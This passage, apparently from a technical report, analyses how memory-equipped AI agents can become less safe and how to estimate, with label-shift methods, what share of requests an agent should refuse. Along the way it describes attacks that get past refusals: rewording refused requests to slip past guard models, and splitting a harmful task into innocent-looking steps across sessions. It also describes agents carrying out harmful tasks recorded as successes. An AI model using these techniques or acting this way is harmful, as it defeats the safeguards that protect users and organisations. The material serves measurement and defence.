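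None of the three corrections is well suited to this problem. If a store has 1,000 entries and one is a rewarded mistake, the class prior is almost the same with or without it. Finding the mistake requires reading the entry and checking which later tasks used it.

### How much could be noise?

BrowserART has only 100 items. For GPT-4o, the 13-point rise in the table has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 27 points if one treats the two tests as independent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 6-point rise has an interval of about −5 to 17.

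These intervals are too wide because both tests used the same 100 tasks. It is better to count the tasks whose outcome changed. In the ReasoningBank runs, the cause coding for GPT-4o is consistent with 20 flips to unsafe, and the net rise was 14, which implies 6 flips to safe. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time. For Claude, the same method gives 11 flips to unsafe and 6 to safe, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The evidence for GPT-4o is therefore fairly good, but the Claude result on this test means little by itself.

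The consistency across models is more convincing. Scores rose for all seven models on all three tests, although these are not seven independent experiments, because four of the models belong to the Qwen3 family and all seven were tested on the same items. An unusually low baseline could still have inflated every comparison for a given model. The length control helps address this because it is close to a second baseline. On BrowserART, its results were within three points of the original baseline for all five models. The two memory systems' results were also within three points of each other, even though one system used a frozen store and the other a growing one.

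The claim of a continuing decline is weaker because it rests on the 800-task run, in which the attack success rate of Qwen3-32B rose by about three points. That is about 20 of the 657 cases, or roughly one standard error of the difference. Zhao and colleagues argue that the decline is not random because the rate never returned to its starting level. But successive tests share most of the same memory, so one early change could keep all the later results high. The run is better evidence for an early, lasting rise in attack success than for a continuing one.

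Variation between whole runs is harder to rule out. When Ye and colleagues repeated their runs on ordinary web tasks, memory increased the standard deviation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons, though with Gemini 2.5 Pro it did so in only 5 of 12. The gap between the best and worst of three runs reached 10 points on a group of 48 tasks. Three more runs with ReasoningBank widened the gap on the 187 shopping tasks from 3 points to 8, so three runs may understate the spread.

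Task order can matter as much. Shuffling the tasks turned ReasoningBank's small gain on WebArena into a loss but made almost no difference on VisualWebArena, a similar benchmark with more images. Ye and colleagues did not measure refusals, so nobody knows whether attack success varies by similar amounts. If it does, a rise of 2 or 3 points in one run, like those of the smaller Qwen3 models on Agent-SafetyBench, could easily disappear or double in the next, though a 12-point rise across seven models probably would not disappear.

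It is also unclear how large these effects are in current models. Zhao and colleagues and Shao and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier. The best evidence on newer models comes from Dabas and colleagues, who included four from 2026. For two of these, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, biased memories increased the share of degraded settings by 43 and 74 percentage points compared with neutral memories. These results are worst cases, because Dabas and colleagues refined their scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, and they concern tool settings rather than refusals. But they suggest that newer models can still treat an irrelevant memory as an instruction.

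## Estimating how many incoming requests should be refused

To tell whether a store under-represents refusal cases, an engineer needs to compare their share of the store (the store share) with their share of incoming requests (the stream share). The engineer can find the store share by labeling the entries, or a random sample of them, and counting the refusal cases. The stream share is harder to find because nobody labels live requests. Counting the agent's own refusals does not give a reliable figure, because the agent wrongly carries out some requests and wrongly refuses others.

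Without the stream share, a change in the store share is hard to interpret. If the office agent's store share falls from 1% to 0.25%, users may be sending fewer harmful requests, or the judge may be rejecting correct refusals. The stream share can also serve as the target for importance weights.

Label-shift estimation uses the outputs of an imperfect detector to estimate what share of incoming requests should be refused. Its proofs and experiments concern ordinary classifiers, so it is an inference that they also apply to an agent's requests.

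### The label-shift assumption

The method needs a calibration sample, which is a set of requests that people have labelled as refusal cases or ordinary tasks. Let x be the content of a request and y its class. Write p for probabilities in the calibration sample and q for probabilities in the live stream. Label shift means that

q(x | y) = p(x | y), while q(y) may differ from p(y).

Suppose that refusal cases can become more or less common, but the mix of requests within each class stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of pneumonia. During an outbreak, more patients have the disease, but it produces the same chest X-rays as before. The assumption would fail if attackers changed their methods.

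Two further conditions are easier to check. Every class in the live stream must also occur in the calibration sample, and the detector must respond differently to each class. If a detector flags 5% of both refusal cases and ordinary tasks, its flag rate cannot be used to estimate the share of either.

The detector must also stay fixed, so it should be a separate model with no access to the experience store. If the agent served as the detector, changes in its memory could make it refuse less often even if the requests stayed the same.

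### From the flag rate to the stream share

The detector sees only the content of a request, so its output ŷ depends on the class only through x. Under label shift, its error rates within each class are therefore the same in the live stream as in the calibration sample:

q(ŷ | y) = p(ŷ | y)

Adding up over the classes gives the frequency of each output in the live stream:

q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ p(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j) = Σⱼ p(ŷ = i, y = j) wⱼ

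Here wⱼ = q(y = j) / p(y = j) is the importance weight of class j. In matrix form this is μ = Cw. The vector μ holds the output frequencies in the live stream, which anyone can count without labels. The matrix C is the joint confusion matrix: its entry in row i and column j is the fraction of the calibration sample that belongs to class j and gets output i. Solving for the weights gives

w = C⁻¹μ

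Lipton and colleagues call this black-box shift estimation, because it uses only the detector's outputs. The detector can be biased or inaccurate, as long as C has an inverse.

With two classes, the calculation fits on one line. Suppose the detector flags 90% of refusal cases (its recall) and 2% of ordinary tasks (its false-positive rate). If s is the stream share, then

flag rate = 0.90s + 0.02(1 − s) = 0.02 + 0.88s

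so s = (flag rate − 0.02) / 0.88. If the detector flags 3.8% of live requests, the stream share is about 2%. Slightly more than half of the flags are false alarms, so taking the flag rate itself as the answer would nearly double the share.

The matrix version gives the same result. In a calibration sample with equal numbers of both classes, C has the rows (0.45, 0.01) for flagged requests and (0.05, 0.49) for the rest. The weights are 0.041 for refusal cases and 1.959 for ordinary tasks. Multiplying each by its calibration share of 50% gives 2% and 98%.

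### How many requests does the estimate need?

The method works reasonably well when 2% of requests should be refused, but not at 0.1%, where nearly all flags are false alarms. The detector then flags about 2.09% of requests, and it would flag 2% even if none should be refused.

A flag rate m measured over n requests has a standard error of √(m(1 − m)/n), and dividing by 0.88 gives the standard error of the estimated share of requests that should be refused. For 1,000 requests, that is 0.51 percentage points, five times the share. Reducing it to 0.05 points takes about 105,600 requests, and even then a 95% interval would run from roughly 0% to 0.2%.

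Labels are far more efficient. The table compares three ways to reach a standard error of 0.05 points when the true share is 0.1%.

| Method | Live requests needed | Requests a person must label |
|---|---|---|
| Use the flag rate alone | 105,600 | 0 |
| Label a random sample | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Label only the flagged requests, then divide by the recall | 4,440 | 93 |

The last method removes false alarms by hand, so the false-positive rate no longer matters, but the estimate still depends on the recall. If the true recall were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would be 0.089% instead of 0.1%, a tolerable error. For a team that can review about a hundred flagged requests, estimating without any labels has little advantage at such low shares.

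The calculation for the flag rate alone also assumed that the engineer knows the false-positive rate exactly. If the engineer uses 2.0% but the true rate is 2.1%, the estimate rises from 0.1% to 0.21%, and more live requests will not fix this. Limiting this error to 0.05 percentage points would take about 100,000 labelled ordinary requests. Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, criticises the standard method for ignoring this kind of noise and returning a single number. Kimura's version treats both the confusion matrix and the live shares as uncertain and gives an interval for each share. It also pools information across similar classes, which would help only if the engineer split refusal cases into types, such as data leaks and fraud.

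### Building the calibration sample

Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the estimated weights. With n calibration requests, m live requests and k classes,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c / σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

where c is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of C. The bound holds with high probability once n exceeds 80 log(n) / σ². Roughly speaking, σ measures how well the detector separates the classes on the calibration sample. When σ is small, small errors in the measured frequencies can turn into large errors in the weights.

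A rare class forces σ to be small, however good the detector is. The smallest singular value is the least length that C can give to a vector of length 1. Take the vector with a 1 for refusal cases and a 0 for ordinary tasks. Multiplying it by C picks out the refusal column, whose entries are non-negative and add up to the share of refusal cases in the calibration sample. The length of such a column is at most the sum of its entries. So

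σ ≤ p(y = refusal case)

A perfect detector makes no errors, so its C is diagonal and σ equals the rarest class's share of the calibration sample. Raising σ above this limit requires a calibration sample in which that class has a larger share. With the detector from the example, σ is 0.009 if refusal cases make up 1% of the calibration sample and 0.43 if they make up half. The condition on n then requires about 16.5 million labelled requests in the first case and about 3,450 in the second.

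The bound exaggerates the practical difference because it covers the worst case and measures errors in the weights, not the shares. An error of 0.1 in the refusal weight changes the estimated share by 0.1 percentage points if the calibration share is 1%, but by 5 points if it is 50%. Sampling is still a problem in practice, because a random sample of 1,000 requests contains about ten refusal cases, too few to measure recall well.

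The engineer should therefore stratify the calibration sample, collecting each class separately instead of taking requests as they come. Lipton and colleagues recommend equal class sizes when nothing is known about the live shares. But an office agent's engineer knows that refusal cases are rare, and at low shares the estimate is much more sensitive to the false-positive rate than to the recall. So after the first few hundred refusal cases, it is more useful to label additional ordinary requests than additional refusal cases.

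Their algorithm also has a safeguard that could turn the correction off unnoticed. If σ falls below a chosen threshold, the algorithm sets every weight to 1, as if nothing had changed. On a calibration sample with 0.1% refusal cases, σ is at most 0.001, so any threshold above that would disable the correction permanently.

### Negative estimates

The two-class formula gives a negative share whenever the detector flags fewer than 2% of requests. Lipton and colleagues note that classes that are rare in the live data can get negative weights. They set these to zero because they use the weights to retrain a classifier, and a negative weight would reward it for making mistakes.

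This rule can estimate the share of refusal cases as zero even when harmful requests are still arriving. Suppose the true share is 0.1% and the batch has 1,000 requests. The detector flags about 21 on average, but nearly half of all batches have 20 flags or fewer. Twenty flags give an estimate of zero, and fewer give negative estimates, which clipping raises to zero. A system that multiplied its stored refusal cases by the resulting weight would ignore them all.

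Clipping also distorts averages. Over many such batches, the raw estimates correctly average 0.1%, but the clipped ones average about 0.26%. It is therefore better to average the raw estimates first and clip only the result. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) likewise keeps negative values because removing them would bias its estimate of a classifier's loss.

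A safer rule is to keep the old weights until there is good evidence of a change. Lipton and colleagues suggest this for classes whose shares change only occasionally, using a test that compares the detector's outputs before and after. If the stream share falls from 1% to 0.1%, the flag rate falls only from 2.9% to 2.1%, so the test would need about 3,200 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level.

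### Maximum likelihood

Basic black-box shift estimation uses only whether the detector flagged a request. Most detectors also give a probability, and a request scored at 99% is more likely to need refusing than one scored at 55%. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) uses these probabilities in an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm.

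Let g(x) be the detector's probability that request x is a refusal case, under the conditions of the calibration sample, and let p now stand for the share of refusal cases in that sample. The algorithm starts with the estimate s = p. Then it repeats:

1. **Update each request.** Adjust the detector's probability to the current estimate of the share, using Bayes' rule:

   h(x) = (s/p)·g(x) / [(s/p)·g(x) + ((1 − s)/(1 − p))·(1 − g(x))]

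2. **Update the share.** Set s to the average of h(x) over all live requests.

The example shows how this converges. In the balanced calibration sample, 97.8% of flagged requests and 9.3% of unflagged ones are refusal cases. Suppose the detector outputs exactly these probabilities and again flags 3.8% of live requests.

| Round | Probability if flagged | Probability if unflagged | New estimate of the share |
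|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 9.3% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 68.9% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 59.0% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Limit | 48.4% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

The first estimate is far too high because the algorithm starts by assuming that half of all requests are refusal cases. Each round lowers the estimated share s, which lowers the probability that a flagged request is a refusal case, so the next estimate is lower again. The estimates converge to the value of s that makes the observed requests most likely, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate.

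The algorithm cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one, because the log-likelihood is a sum of logarithms of linear functions of the shares and is therefore concave. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) proves this. Saerens and colleagues had earlier warned that the algorithm might get stuck.

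Both methods gave 2.0% here because the detector had only two possible scores. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that black-box shift estimation is roughly maximum likelihood applied after the detector's scores are reduced to a few coarse categories. Keeping the finer scores lowered the mean squared error of the weights by a factor of 2 to 10 in the paper's experiments, which used simulated data, handwritten digits and small photographs. One simulation included a class with a 1% share, but the method was given the true probabilities, which no real detector has.

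In Saerens and colleagues' test, the errors were larger than chance can explain. They trained a neural network on equal numbers of two artificial classes and applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases. When the true share was 10%, EM's estimates averaged 14.7% over ten runs, and the confusion-matrix method's averaged 18.1%. At a true share of 20%, the averages were 21.4% and 24.2%. They measured the confusion matrix on the network's training data, which probably made the network look too accurate and left some false alarms in the confusion-matrix estimates.

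The corrected probabilities were still useful. At the 10% share, EM raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true share would have given. But the experiment didn't include shares below 10%, and an error of 4.7 points would be 47 times as large as a 0.1% share.

Several variants try to reduce the noise in the estimate or the preparation it requires. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) starts from the confusion matrix but adds a penalty that pulls every weight towards 1, which steadies the estimate when data are scarce. With a balanced calibration sample, however, a weight of 1 means a share of 50%, so the penalty raises the estimated share of a rare class. *ELSA* (Tian, Zhang and Zhao, 2023) finds the weights by solving linear equations built from the detector's probabilities. Its estimates were competitive with those of calibrated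 maximum likelihood, without the separate calibration step.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes a method that starts with the detector's most confident predictions and works down, updating its estimate of the class shares as it goes. The method beat EM on handwritten digits and small photographs, but it counts only the most likely class for each item and assumes that confident predictions are almost always right. About half of the example detector's confident flags are wrong, and the method would return 3.8%, the raw flag rate.

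### Why calibration matters

EM assumes that the detector's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that among requests it scores at 90%, 90% are refusal cases. Modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, and for a rare class, a small calibration error can ruin the estimate.

Suppose the example detector still flags the same requests but reports a slightly wrong probability for them. It flags 3.8% of live requests, and there are enough requests to ignore sampling error. The correct share to refuse is 2.0%.

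| Reported probability for flagged requests | Implied false-positive rate | Estimated stream share |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.8% | 0% |
| 97.8% (correct) | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 99% | 0.9% | 3.3% |

A reported probability of 95% implies that the detector flags 4.8% of ordinary tasks. It flagged only 3.8% of live requests, so EM attributes every flag to false alarms and estimates that no requests should be refused. This result comes from an error of less than three percentage points in the reported probability.

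Garg and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Their bound on the error has two parts, one due to sampling and one due to miscalibration. The sampling part shrinks with the square root of the number of live requests, but the miscalibration part does not shrink as more requests arrive, and reducing it requires labelled data.

The usual repair, temperature scaling, divides the detector's raw scores by a constant, which makes the detector more or less confident overall. Alexandari and colleagues found that this can leave a systematic bias towards some classes, so they add a separate correction for each class. With two classes, this means fitting a slope and an intercept on the labelled sample. EM with this correction outperformed both confusion-matrix methods on digits, photographs and scans for diabetic eye disease.

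They also start EM with p set to the detector's average probability on the calibration sample, rather than the fraction of refusal cases in it. Suppose the sample has 1% refusal cases but the detector's average probability is 3%. If live requests are exactly like the sample, the average will be 3% there too. EM would then wrongly detect a change in the stream if it started from 1%, but not if it started from 3%. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, with enough data and no shift, EM stays at its starting share only if that share is the detector's average probability.

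This fix does not replace calibration. In the first row of the table, using the average probability as the starting share still gives an estimate of 0%.

### A share that keeps moving

So far the stream share has been fixed, but in practice it changes as attackers come and go. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that label-shift methods typically assume a single batch of live data. The simplest extension applies the same formula to a moving window of recent requests. Lipton and colleagues point out that a longer window lowers the sampling error but makes the estimate less current.

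The trade-off is severe for rare refusal cases. If the office agent receives 1,000 requests a day, a window of 105,600 requests covers 15 weeks. A two-week campaign of harmful requests would end long before it made up most of the window. Reviewing flagged requests by hand gives the same precision in four or five days.

Bai and colleagues study the case where the shares change in every round. Their system applies black-box shift estimation to each new batch and uses the result to update a classifier. They measure its dynamic regret, which is its total excess loss compared with the best possible classifier for each round. Over T rounds the regret grows no faster than

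V^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

where V is the sum of all changes in the class shares from one round to the next. No algorithm can improve on this rate in general, and theirs does not need to know V in advance. If V stays the same while the number of rounds grows eightfold, the average excess loss per round halves. A second version does better when the changes follow a pattern, such as a regular cycle.

The guarantee covers the classifier's average loss, which can be low even if the classifier performs badly on a rare class. If 0.1% of requests should be refused, a classifier that never flags anything is wrong only 0.1% of the time. The smallest singular value also appears in the analysis, so a weak detector is a problem here as well.

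*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) offers a Bayesian alternative that uses a version of EM to update the class shares as each request arrives. Its batch form adds αⱼ − 1 imaginary observations to the count for each class j, where αⱼ is proportional to the current estimate of that class's share. Such additions normally steady an estimate, but for a class with a share of 0.1%, αⱼ exceeds 1 only if the constant of proportionality is above about 1,000. With a smaller constant, the addition is negative and pushes the rare class's estimated share further down.

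### Models without a training prior

An engineer may prefer to ask an existing language model whether a request is a refusal case, which is easier than training a detector. But EM needs a starting share p, and a prompted model has no training set for this task from which to take one.

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested a substitute called the implicit prior in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*. The implicit prior is the model's average predicted probability for each class on a set of unlabelled examples. Alexandari and colleagues use the same quantity for trained classifiers. Iqbal and colleagues tested it on models that return probabilities for a list of options instead of writing text, mainly Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026.

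The experiment used five public datasets: two of requests to digital assistants and one each of financial news, hateful and offensive posts (HateXplain), and question types. The researchers simulated label shift by resampling each test set to 50 different class mixes. They compared Jev's calibration error with and without EM. This error is the average gap between the model's confidence in its answers and how often they are right.

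EM with the implicit prior lowered the error by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on HateXplain, the two datasets where Jev was worst calibrated. On the other three, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance after correction for multiple tests. When the researchers drew five other sets of class mixes, the gains on both financial news and HateXplain ranged from 1.7 to 2.5 points.

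Labels helped much more than label-free EM. On HateXplain, the average error under shift was 27.1% without correction, 25.4% with label-free EM, and 7.1% with EM after calibration on about 1,900 labelled examples. Labels also made it possible to replace Jev, because a classifier trained on 100 to 250 labelled posts classified posts better.

The implicit prior can work even when it is far from the actual class shares. On HateXplain, hate speech made up 31% of the examples, but the three specialised models gave it an average probability of 44% to 58%. EM relies on how the model's average probability changes between the two datasets, so a constant bias largely cancels out. Starting from the true class shares increased the error, from 10.7% to 17.2% for Jev on financial news, because EM then treated the model's bias as a change in the data.

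The test by Iqbal and colleagues is the closest so far to a prompted refusal detector, but refusal cases are rare, which creates problems their test did not face. They measured calibration error, not the error of the estimated shares, and they state that EM with an implicit prior may not converge to the true share when the model is miscalibrated. They also add 0.001 to each class's average probability before rescaling, so that no class starts at zero. This roughly doubles the starting share of a class with an average probability of 0.1%.

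Jev also rounds its probabilities to two decimals. A request with a 0.4% chance of being a refusal case gets a probability of zero, and it stays at zero because EM only multiplies it by a weight. On the five datasets, Jev gave the correct answer a probability of zero for 0.4% to 7% of examples. Users cannot pin Jev's version, so a vendor update could change the detector's error rates even if the requests stay the same.

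## When the label-shift assumption fails

Label-shift estimators assume that refusal cases become more or less common but otherwise stay the same. An agent's users, tools and memory can all break this assumption. Let r and f be the detector's recall and false-positive rate on the calibration sample, and r′ and f′ the same rates on live requests. If the true stream share is s and there is plenty of data, then

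estimated share − s = [s(r′ − r) + (1 − s)(f′ − f)] / (r − f)

Because s is small, a change in the false-positive rate shifts the estimate much more than an equal change in recall. The examples below use the earlier detector, which has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. The live rates are invented.

### Reworded requests

After a refusal, a user can make the same request sound more innocent. Suppose this lowers the detector's recall from 90% to 50% while refusal cases make up 2% of requests. The detector flags half of them and 2% of everything else, or 2.96% of all requests. The estimate is then (2.96% − 2%) / 0.88, or about 1.1%, which is too low. Collecting more live requests will not correct it.

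Retries also add refusal cases. If 10 of the office agent's 1,000 requests are refusal cases, and each refused user sends one reworded version, the true share of refusal cases rises from 1% to 2%, but the estimate rises only to 1.5%.

A large fall in recall is plausible. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models, which screen text for harmful content. The best model overall was right on 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of new ones, while another model's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. One suspected cause is that the training data included the public prompts. If so, a calibration sample taken from public benchmarks would overstate recall even before users reworded anything.

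Not every user rewords a refused prompt. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used chat logs to compare what users did after the same model refused a risky prompt with what they did after it answered a nearly identical one. In 7 of the 13 groups with precise estimates, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In another group, the users who persisted mostly sent nearly the same text again. Departures and repeats change the stream share but need not change recall, so the estimator could handle both. But these were ordinary chats, and someone trying to misuse an office agent may try harder.

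### New tools

Suppose the office agent gets a payment tool. Refusal cases still make up 1% of requests, but legitimate payments now make up 10%, and the detector wrongly flags a tenth of these payments because it has rarely seen any. The overall flag rate is then 3.68%, and the estimated share of refusal cases is 1.9%, nearly twice the true share.

Suppose fraudulent payment requests make up another 1%, replacing some other ordinary work, and the detector flags only 2% of them. The flag rate is again 3.68% and the estimate is again 1.9%, but the true share is 2%. The flag rate can be the same whether a company has no payment fraud or payment fraud makes up half of its refusal cases, so the true share can't be determined from the flag rate alone.

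Treating payment fraud as a separate class does not help. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) note in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* that the usual weights exist only for classes in the source data. Payment fraud has a calibration share of zero, so it has no such weight.

### Requests split into steps

A harmful task can also be split across several requests. A user might ask an agent, in separate requests, to compile a salary list, create a shared folder, and give a consultant access to the folder. Someone labelling each request alone might call all three ordinary. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided 600 harmful goals into innocent-looking questions, and eight language models answered about 90% of them without even a partial refusal.

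In this case the stream share depends on what one counts. Suppose 1,000 requests contain four attacks of five steps each and nothing else harmful. The share is 0% if one judges each request alone, 2% if one counts every step, and 0.4% if one counts each attack as one task. A detector that sees one request at a time may flag the steps no more often than it flags ordinary tasks. Its estimate would then be about 0%, which is too low if one counts either steps or attacks.

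The engineer therefore has to choose a unit first, and both the detector and the human labellers need to receive related requests together. Liao and colleagues trained a small retrieval model to find earlier requests that serve the same hidden aim, because ordinary similarity search mostly finds requests with similar wording.

### Labels that depend on the agent's decisions

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes data in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes are observed. For example, a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge grants release. The defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample, so a model's accuracy on them can be misleading.

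Agents have the same problem, because after a refusal nobody finds out whether the task would have been harmless. They also have a worse problem, which is that harmful tasks they carry out can go unnoticed. A lender will notice if a borrower who should have been refused eventually defaults, but when the office agent sends the salary file to an outsider, the judge may record a success.

Suppose an engineer takes the calibration labels from the agent's own history, labeling refused requests as refusal cases and completed ones as ordinary tasks. Of 1,000 requests, 20 are actually refusal cases. The agent refuses 12 of them, carries out the other 8, and refuses no ordinary tasks. If live requests follow the same pattern, the estimated share of refusal cases is 1.2%, the share that the agent refused, instead of the true 2%. A better detector would give the same estimate, because the wrong labels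 distort both its measured recall and its measured false-positive rate.

If the agent later refuses only 4 of the 20 harmful requests and the engineer recalibrates, the estimate falls to 0.4%. Harmful requests would seem to be getting rarer as the agent became less safe. If the original agent had also refused 30 ordinary tasks, the estimate would have been 4.2%. The estimate is too high when the agent wrongly refuses more requests than it wrongly accepts, and too low when it wrongly refuses fewer.

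Reweighting often cannot correct data in which past decisions determined which cases were labeled. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections for selection bias can fail even when the data include every factor behind those decisions. One reason is that reweighting cannot supply labels for a type of case that has none.

Retraining can make matters worse when the model's own decisions determine which outcomes are observed. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would repay a loan, but the lender's model favours a group that makes up 10% of applicants, and the lender accepts only that group. All the observed loans are repaid, so retraining strengthens the preference to the maximum the model allows. If the lender had also seen outcomes for the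 other 90%, retraining would have removed the preference.

A more cautious approach is to calculate how wrong the answer could be. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that past data can show how a stricter lending policy would have done, but can only put bounds on the results of a more lenient one. Suppose the current version of the office agent refuses some requests that a new version would carry out, and these make up 0.5% of all requests. Without labels for them, the difference between the two versions' error rates could be half a point higher or lower than the estimate from the remaining data. Valdrighi and colleagues build such bounds into retraining by assuming the worst plausible outcome for each rejected case. In a lending simulation, this method performed nearly as well as retraining with every label.

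### When the correction changes the data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change what they predict. If a bank expects a borrower to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ be the model's loss on a data point Z. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

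θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θₜ)} ℓ(Z; θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data do not respond too strongly to changes in the model. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge.

In an agent, the store M takes the place of θ. Label-shift estimation needs a fixed labeled source distribution and a fixed unlabeled target distribution. An agent provides neither, because its episodes feed back into its store and today's target data become part of tomorrow's source data. If the engineer uses weights computed from D(M) to build a new store M′, the agent will then produce data from D(M′), for which those weights may be wrong.

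Suppose an engineer sets the weight of refusal memories from the estimated stream share. At an estimate of 2%, the agent refuses firmly, users reword their requests, recall drops to 50%, and the next estimate is 1.1%. The engineer lowers the weight, and the agent becomes more lenient. Users return to plain wording, and the estimate goes back to 2%. The correction keeps switching although the true share never changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, treats slightly changing an input to get a different outcome as part of performative prediction.

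*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of online learning methods converges to stability, but a stable agent can still be unsafe. In the urn model, an agent that copied its memory 80% of the time settled at refusing only 24% of harmful requests. In their 2023 review, *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning about the world from steering it. An agent that carries out every request and records each one as a success has steered its own history so that no request appears to have needed refusing.

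Keeping the detector separate from the store and using human labels for calibration removes the agent's mistakes from the estimate, but users can still react to the agent's refusals.

### Remedies and the labels they need

| Remedy | Labelled calibration requests | Labelled live requests | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed label shift | All classes | None | Each class changes only slightly |
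| Label shift within segments | All classes in every segment | None | Each class stays the same within a segment |
| Open-set label shift | Old classes only | None | Old classes stay the same, and some inputs can come only from them |
| Score test for a breach | All classes | None | The breach leaves a trace in the scores |
| Random audit | None | Hundreds or thousands | Reviewers label correctly |

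**Relaxed label shift** lets the content of each class change slightly. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested it on 560 pairs of source and target data from 14 datasets, including images, medical records and online comments. They balanced the classes during training, then adjusted the classifier to the estimated class shares. When class shares changed a lot, this often raised the accuracy of existing methods by 2 to 10 percentage points.

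The share estimators were not guaranteed to work in these tests, and whether they did depended on how the content changed. A small change that would be tolerable for a class with a 20% share can make the estimate for a rare class mostly error.

Another option is to assume label shift only within segments. Wilkins-Reeves, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply Robust Estimation for Local Distribution Shifts with Multiple Domains*, give the example of flu, which causes different symptoms in children and adults but may cause the same symptoms within each group from year to year. An engineer could estimate a separate share for each of the agent's tools. This would keep growth in legitimate payments from looking like a rise in data leaks, but each tool would need its own labels and enough traffic.

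**Open-set label shift** allows one new class to appear. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, first estimate the relative shares of the old classes, then reweight the old data to match and estimate how much of the live data the reweighted data does not account for. Across seven datasets, the average error in the new class's share ranged from 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points, and it was 6.1 points on the only text dataset. The new classes in those tests made up 22% to 64% of the data. If payment fraud had a 1% share, errors of this size would be about as large as the share itself, or larger. The method also detects anything new, harmful or not, so it could count legitimate payments as part of the new class. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) develops statistical inference for the class shares, but it too assumes that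 the contents of the old classes do not change.

Testing whether the label-shift assumption has failed requires more than a yes-or-no detector, because any flag rate from 2% to 90% is consistent with some share of refusal cases in the stream. Suppose a detector gives strong and weak flags, and in the calibration sample 70% of refusal cases get a strong flag and 20% a weak one, compared with 0.5% and 1.5% of ordinary tasks. If the share of refusal cases had fallen to 1.1%, about 43% of flags would be strong. If rewording had instead left 20% of refusal cases with a strong flag and 30% with a weak one, only 30% of flags would be strong. If the calibration rates were known exactly, a test would need about 6,700 requests for an 80% chance of detecting the failure.

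Some violations of the label-shift assumption cannot be detected from the detector's scores. Recall would also drop to 50% if the detector began to score 45% of refusal cases exactly as it scores ordinary tasks and the rest stayed the same. The scores would then match those of a stream with a true refusal share of 1.1%, so no test on them could reveal the refusal cases that now resemble ordinary tasks.

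Random audits can find those cases because reviewers read requests whether or not the detector flagged them. Reviewing only the flagged requests and dividing by the old recall would give 1.1% again. The sample must also include tasks that the agent completed and recorded as successes. If the true share is 2%, labelling 750 random requests estimates it with a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points.

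Such a sample would contain about 15 refusal cases, which is enough to check for a large fall in recall. The chance that the detector flags ten or fewer of them is about 1% if recall is still 90%, and 94% if it has fallen to 50%. If the true share of refusal cases were 0.1%, finding 15 would take about 15,000 labels.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly mark 1% of ordinary requests as refusal cases, a true share of 2% looks like 3%. Kireyev's two automated judges agreed on only 89% of responses when deciding whether a model had refused, and deciding whether it should have refused is probably harder. A second reviewer could check every request that the first one marks as a refusal case.

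Requests the agent refused are especially hard to label because reviewers have to guess what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses a similar problem in neurology, where treatment decisions determine whether a patient's recovery outcome is observed. It uses expert judgments for the other patients and evaluates those patients separately from patients whose outcomes are certain. An agent audit could do the same, so that guesses about refused requests do not hide errors in the tasks the agent completed.

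## How many refusal cases to keep, and what they cost in completed tasks

Suppose an audit shows that the office agent should refuse 1% of its requests, but refusal cases make up only 0.25% of its store. The engineer still has to choose a target share of refusal cases for the store.

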